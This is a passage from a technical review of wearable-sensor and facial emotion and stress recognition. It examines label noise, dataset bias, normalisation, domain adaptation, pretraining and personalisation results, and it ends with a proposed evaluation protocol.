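Those reports are uncertain. In the daily-life stress task that Saha and colleagues used, software on the watch detected bodily events, and an app then asked the wearers about some of them and whether they had been stressed. The calm examples therefore also come from moments when the body was doing something unusual, which makes the task harder. The team counted "unsure" as stressed and dropped 19 participants who rarely answered or always gave the same rating. Face labels are unreliable too. Two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the AffectNet images they both labelled, according to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*.

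Uncertain labels are less of a problem for pretraining, which doesn't use labels, and artefacts may be less of a problem too. Saha and colleagues deliberately left the noise in their recordings, arguing that it carries information about what the wearer is doing. This is plausible for recognising movement. But if people who are stressed at work happen to move their wrists more, a model meant to detect stress could learn to detect movement instead.

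Large samples can also be narrow. *OpenMHC* (2026) reports that WBM, a model for wearable data, was pretrained on data from 161,855 people, of whom 62% were male and 79% White. In the face datasets that Gaya-Morey and colleagues collected, 55% of the images show people estimated or known to be between 20 and 40, and only 7% show people over 60. Adding another hundred thousand photographs from the same searches would barely change those proportions, so a developer who needs a model to work for older people would do better to look for older faces.

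## Which training methods narrow the gap?

Labelled recordings from the new person or setting seem to help most, but nearly all the evidence comes from tests within a single laboratory dataset. Methods that need no such labels have smaller or less certain effects. Many of the gains shrink on data from daily life or when compared with a simple baseline.

### Rescaling each person's signals

The simplest method changes the data and not the model. It needs some signals from the new wearer, but no training on them. Suppose Anna's heart rate is 60 beats a minute at rest and 80 under stress, while Ben's is 80 at rest and 110 under stress. At 80, Anna is stressed and Ben is calm, so no single threshold works for both. Min-max scaling replaces each value x with

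(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

using the person's own lowest and highest values. Anna and Ben then both score 0 at rest and 1 under stress, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two states.

This works only if the recording contains both states. If Anna's device recorded only one quiet evening, with a heart rate between 58 and 64, then 64 becomes 1 and the model classifies it as stress. If Anna ran for a bus and reached 140, a stressed heart rate of 80 becomes 0.25 and the model misses it.

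A less obvious problem with standardising is that it subtracts the person's average before dividing by the standard deviation, and that average depends on how often the person is stressed. Suppose Anna's heart rate averages 60 when she is calm and 80 when she is stressed, with a standard deviation of 5 around each level. In a session that is half stress, her overall average is 70, and a threshold set there gives false alarms in about 2% of calm windows. In a week with 5% stress, her average is 61, and the same rule gives false alarms in 42% of calm windows. Scaling with a few minutes of known calm, as Prajod and colleagues did, avoids this problem but can't show how strongly the person reacts to stress.

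Results differ on how much rescaling helps. *SensEmo* (2024), a smartwatch system tested on 22 graduate students with videos and music, reports that personal calibration raised accuracy from 27.4% to 88.9%. *Methods for personalized affect recognition from physiological signals in real life* (Perz, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, found no significant benefit from standardising ECG recordings within each person on four laboratory datasets. On AMIGOS, one of the four, F1 for arousal was 0.62 without standardisation and 0.63 with it. But this is little evidence about rescaling heart rate itself, because standardising an ECG trace changes the height of the heartbeats and not the time between them, so it would not remove the difference between Anna and Ben.

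### Adding noise and hiding the dataset

Augmentation adds altered copies of recordings to the training data. To prepare a laboratory model for a loose wristband, a developer can cut gaps into the pulse signal or add artefacts recorded from a moving wrist, and keep the original labels. The noise has to resemble what the device will pick up in use, because a disturbance in time with the wearer's footsteps can look like a pulse, whereas random flicker is easy to average out. The developer also has to add the noise equally to calm and stressed windows, or the model can learn to tell them apart by the noise.

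Augmentation can't help when the sensor is working but the signal is ambiguous. The models of Uendes and colleagues mistook most walking and housework for stress, even though their training data included real recordings of both.

With several source datasets, a developer can also train the network to produce features that don't indicate which dataset a recording came from. The developer trains a second classifier to identify the dataset from these features, and penalises the network when the classifier is right. When Suresh and colleagues tried this on faces, average accuracy hardly changed.

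The method can remove information about emotion along with information about the dataset. In FEEL's labelling, 50% of WESAD's segments and 86% of ForDigitStress's are high arousal. With equal numbers of segments from each, someone could correctly guess a segment's dataset 68% of the time from its correct arousal label alone. The penalty would therefore apply even to a perfect arousal detector.

### Matching unlabelled recordings

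If the developer has unlabelled recordings from the new setting, training can push the network towards features that look alike in both settings. One measure of how far apart two sets of features are is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are the features of two laboratory windows, t and t′ are those of two home windows, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, a laboratory window is on average as similar to a home window as to another laboratory window, and the terms cancel. The developer adds MMD² to the training loss, so training encourages the network to classify the laboratory data well while keeping the two sets of features close together.

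Adversarial training uses a classifier in place of a formula. The classifier learns to tell laboratory features from home features, and each training step changes the weights θ of the feature network as follows:

θ ← θ − η (∂L₁/∂θ − β ∂L₂/∂θ)

L₁ is the emotion loss on labelled laboratory data, L₂ is the loss of the classifier that tells the settings apart, η is the step size and β sets the balance between the two losses. The minus sign before β reverses the gradient of L₂, which moves the weights in the direction that makes the settings harder to tell apart.

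Both methods can align the wrong classes when the frequency of stress differs between settings. Suppose the model correctly classifies every laboratory window, half of which are stressed, and training has made the laboratory and home feature distributions identical. The model will then label half of the home windows as stressed too. If only 5% of those windows are stressed, at least 45% of all home windows are false alarms, and at most one alarm in ten is correct. This would happen even if stress produced the same signals in both places, in which case the model would have worked perfectly without matching. In the bound on transfer, matching has reduced d to zero and raised λ to at least 0.45.

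Matching the laboratory and home data can fail even when the class frequencies are equal, because pairing calm at home with stress in the laboratory, and stress at home with calm in the laboratory, also produces a perfect match. A developer can reweight the laboratory data to match the share of stress expected at home, but has to know that share.

Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, used unlabelled data without matching distributions. For each 60-second window in WESAD, a frozen general-purpose network finds the 16 most similar windows from the same person. A small transformer then uses them to adjust its choice between baseline, stress and amusement. These are the accuracies on held-out people with the best of three frozen networks:

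| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random forest | 80.7% |
| Transformer alone | 84.0% |
| With similar windows from the same person | 87.9% |
| With similar windows from other WESAD participants | 78.9% |
| With similar windows from another dataset, K-EmoCon | 83.5% |

The gain depended on the person's own history. Recordings of debates from K-EmoCon, made with the same type of wristband, added nothing.

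Part of the gain may come from using a longer stretch of signal. The windows start three seconds apart, so the 16 most similar ones could be mostly immediate neighbours, which reach 24 seconds further in each direction. However, accuracy fell to 81.5% when Simon and Chetouani replaced the frozen network with one trained on WESAD's own signals. This counts against the explanation, because that network could presumably find neighbours too. Repeating the test without overlapping windows would be more conclusive.

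### Pretraining on unlabelled recordings

Self-supervised pretraining trains a network on a task that needs no emotion labels. Perz used WildECG, a network pretrained on TILES, a large collection of ECG recorded outside the laboratory. During pretraining, each recording was altered with up to four of eight changes, such as masking a segment, adding noise, stretching time or turning the trace upside down, and the network learned to identify them. To do this, it has to represent what an ordinary heartbeat looks like. The developer then trains the network further on a small labelled dataset. Pulse-PPG and the Augsburg encoders follow the same two steps with different pretraining tasks.

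Across Perz's four datasets, each with labels for arousal and valence, the pretrained network reached an average F1 of 0.58 over both classes. The same network scored 0.40 without pretraining, and always giving the same answer scored 0.39. The training data included other recordings of all the test participants.

The gain is large, but the comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining. Without pretraining, the network was too big for these datasets and learned almost nothing, so even a barely working smaller model would have beaten it. A random forest using heart rate variability would be a more informative baseline.

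Pretraining can also make a network discard information needed to recognize emotion. Some methods train the network to produce the same features for a recording and an altered copy of it. If one alteration stretches the recording in time, which slows the apparent pulse, the network learns to discard heart rate.

### A few labels from the new person

Fine-tuning takes a model trained on other people and continues its training on a small labelled sample from the new person. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Personalized Deep Learning Models for Affect Recognition*, tested it with three types of network on five laboratory datasets, and then on K-EmoPhone, which comes from the daily lives of 47 people. The table gives AUROC (chance is 0.5), averaged over the networks and, where a dataset has both, over arousal and valence:

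| Dataset | Label | General model | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WESAD | Phase of the session | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| K-EmoCon | Self-report | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| CASE | Self-report | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| AMIGOS | Self-report | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ASCERTAIN | Self-report | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| K-EmoPhone (daily life) | Self-report | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Fine-tuning was the best of the five approaches in 14 of the 27 combinations of laboratory dataset, label and network. It beat the general model in 23, and the average gain over all 27 was 0.045. However, each fine-tuned score is the best test result from eight settings, which differed in how many layers and how much personal data the team used.

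The statistical evidence for personalisation is weak. Of 108 comparisons between a personalised and a general model, only four reached the lenient threshold of p < 0.1, and chance alone would produce about five improvements at that level. However, Han and colleagues used a test that treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, which makes a real improvement harder to detect than it would be with a paired test.

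Fine-tuning also used 20% to 50% of each person's data. In K-EmoPhone, that was more than 100 labels per person, and fine-tuning still did not improve results.

Han and colleagues also tried personalising models without the new person's labels, by training only on people of similar age and gender or with similar personality scores. On WESAD, this lowered AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86. Dividing the dataset's 15 people into groups leaves very few to train on in each, and people of the same age and gender may not react to stress in the same way.

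Simon and Chetouani report a much larger gain from fewer labels. Fine-tuning on about 8 labelled windows from the new person raised accuracy on WESAD from 84% to 88%, and fine-tuning on about 40 raised it to 96%. They don't say how they chose the windows. If they chose at random, about 32% of the test windows would share some of their signal with a labelled window when 8 were labelled, and about 86% would when 40 were.

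Even choosing windows carefully wouldn't fully solve this, because WESAD contains only one stress test per person. If a model is trained and tested on the same person's stress, both sets of stress data must come from the same ten-minute event. *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* (2023) concludes from WESAD that personal models are better, but the dataset can't show whether such a model would recognise that person's stress on another day.

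Perz trained personal models on datasets with many film clips per person, and kept all the windows from one recording on the same side of the split. This is a better test, since the model meets a new clip. The scores are F1 averaged over both classes:

| Dataset and label | New people: constant | New people: general model | Own data: constant | Own data: personal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
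| AMIGOS, arousal | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| ASCERTAIN, arousal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| CASE, arousal | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| DREAMER, arousal | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| AMIGOS, valence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ASCERTAIN, valence | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| CASE, valence | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| DREAMER, valence | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The personal models score higher everywhere, and these are the best results for personalisation with self-reported emotions. But some of the baselines are odd. A constant answer can't score above 0.5 when both classes are present, so the 0.62 for CASE means that some test sets contained only one class. Always choosing the larger class can't score below 0.33, yet one figure is 0.32. In test sets with a single class, a personal model can get a perfect score by always giving the same answer, so the published scores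 may be too high.

The same networks failed when Perz trained them to predict the exact rating instead of whether it was high or low. Both personal and general models had significantly larger errors than a baseline that always predicts the average rating.

### Personalisation in daily life

An earlier experiment in the dissertation tested whether a model for a new study needs to be trained on data from that study. Perz and colleagues asked people in daily life whether they were feeling an intense emotion. They trained models on 237 reports, either from an earlier group or from the first two weeks of a new one, and tested them on the new group's next two weeks. Across 16 models, training on the new group instead of the earlier one raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points, or about 7 more correct predictions on the 138 test reports. The same five people supplied the new training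 data and the test data, so the gain may have come from training on those people as well as from training on the same study.

None of the 16 models trained on the new group had a higher F1 for intense emotion than always answering "intense", which would score 0.64. The best model scored 0.63. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 53% for always answering "neutral", so there was some signal.

In a larger study, Perz followed 167 people for a month and added personal information to the models' inputs. Personality scores raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 for intense emotion from 0.49 to 0.67, and adding demographic details raised it to 0.70. A baseline that always gave the same answer scored 0.46.

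This gain probably comes from recognizing individuals and has little to do with their bodily signals. The same people appear in the training and test data, and each person's combination of personality, age and occupation is nearly unique, so the model can use it to identify them and predict their usual answer. Comparing the model with a rule that always predicts each person's most common answer would show how much the sensors add.

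### Which gains survive a stricter test?

A competition that Perz helped to organise in 2023 shows how much depends on the test. Twelve teams predicted continuous ratings of arousal and valence from bodily signals in CASE, under four ways of separating training and test data. Some teams mixed data between parts that should have stayed separate. The table gives the average error, so lower is better:

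| Tested on | Always the average rating | Best team with no mixing reported | Best team that mixed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other times in the same recordings | 1.54 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| New people | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| New emotions | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.70 |
| New emotion-inducing videos | 1.25 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

Without mixing, the advantage over the average rating almost disappeared for new emotions and vanished for new videos. The improvement for new people may not come entirely from their bodily signals, because the best team trained a separate model for each video, and such a model can predict how people usually react to that video.

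All of these results come from one laboratory dataset, recorded with one set of sensors. Transfer to a new dataset is a harder test because the people, videos and equipment all change at once. The Torino study ran this test, and its best models fine-tuned on target labels still performed slightly worse than the best models trained only on the target dataset.

The choice of simple baseline also affects how much a new method appears to improve accuracy. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) tested two classical models on wrist-sensor data from EmoWear, with summary statistics as inputs and test subjects who were absent from training. Logistic regression distinguished high from low arousal with 54% accuracy, and a random forest did so with 76%. Judging by the scores for each class, about 55% of the cases were low arousal, so logistic regression was no better than always answering "low". A new network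 with 70% accuracy would seem a large improvement if it were compared only with logistic regression, even though it was less accurate than the random forest.

### A test protocol

To test a training method, a developer should hold out whole datasets, including at least one from daily life, and train on the others. The developer should not use the held-out labels to choose the network, the features, the decision threshold or the length of training. The developer can make those choices with leave-one-dataset-out tests among the training datasets, write them down, and then run the final test once.

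Methods that need data from the target setting require a further split of that data. Unlabelled recordings used for matching should come from people who are not in the test set. Per-person scaling should use only what the device would have recorded by the time of each prediction, which rules out scaling by the whole session. Labels for fine-tuning should come from earlier days than the test. The developer should report how many separate stressful events those labels cover as well as how many windows, because forty windows from one speech are closer to one example than to forty.

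The main score should be balanced accuracy on each dataset, reported next to three baselines: a constant answer, a random forest using simple features, and a model trained on the target dataset. If the method uses a person's labels or profile, that person's most common answer should be a fourth baseline.

Results for each person are needed because an average can hide who benefits. Han and colleagues tested one general network that had an average AUROC of 0.915 on WESAD, with a standard deviation of 0.203. Fourteen people at 0.97 and one at 0.15 would produce almost exactly those figures. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.973, which could mean a small improvement for everyone or a large one for a single person. Simon and Chetouani do report the share of people who gained from retrieval: 65% to 79%, depending on the frozen network.

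Finally, the developer should describe the sensors. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Kosal Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that widely used datasets often omit electrode position, calibration and signal quality. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a better score on a new dataset could be due to a difference in how the sensors were worn, such as a tighter strap.
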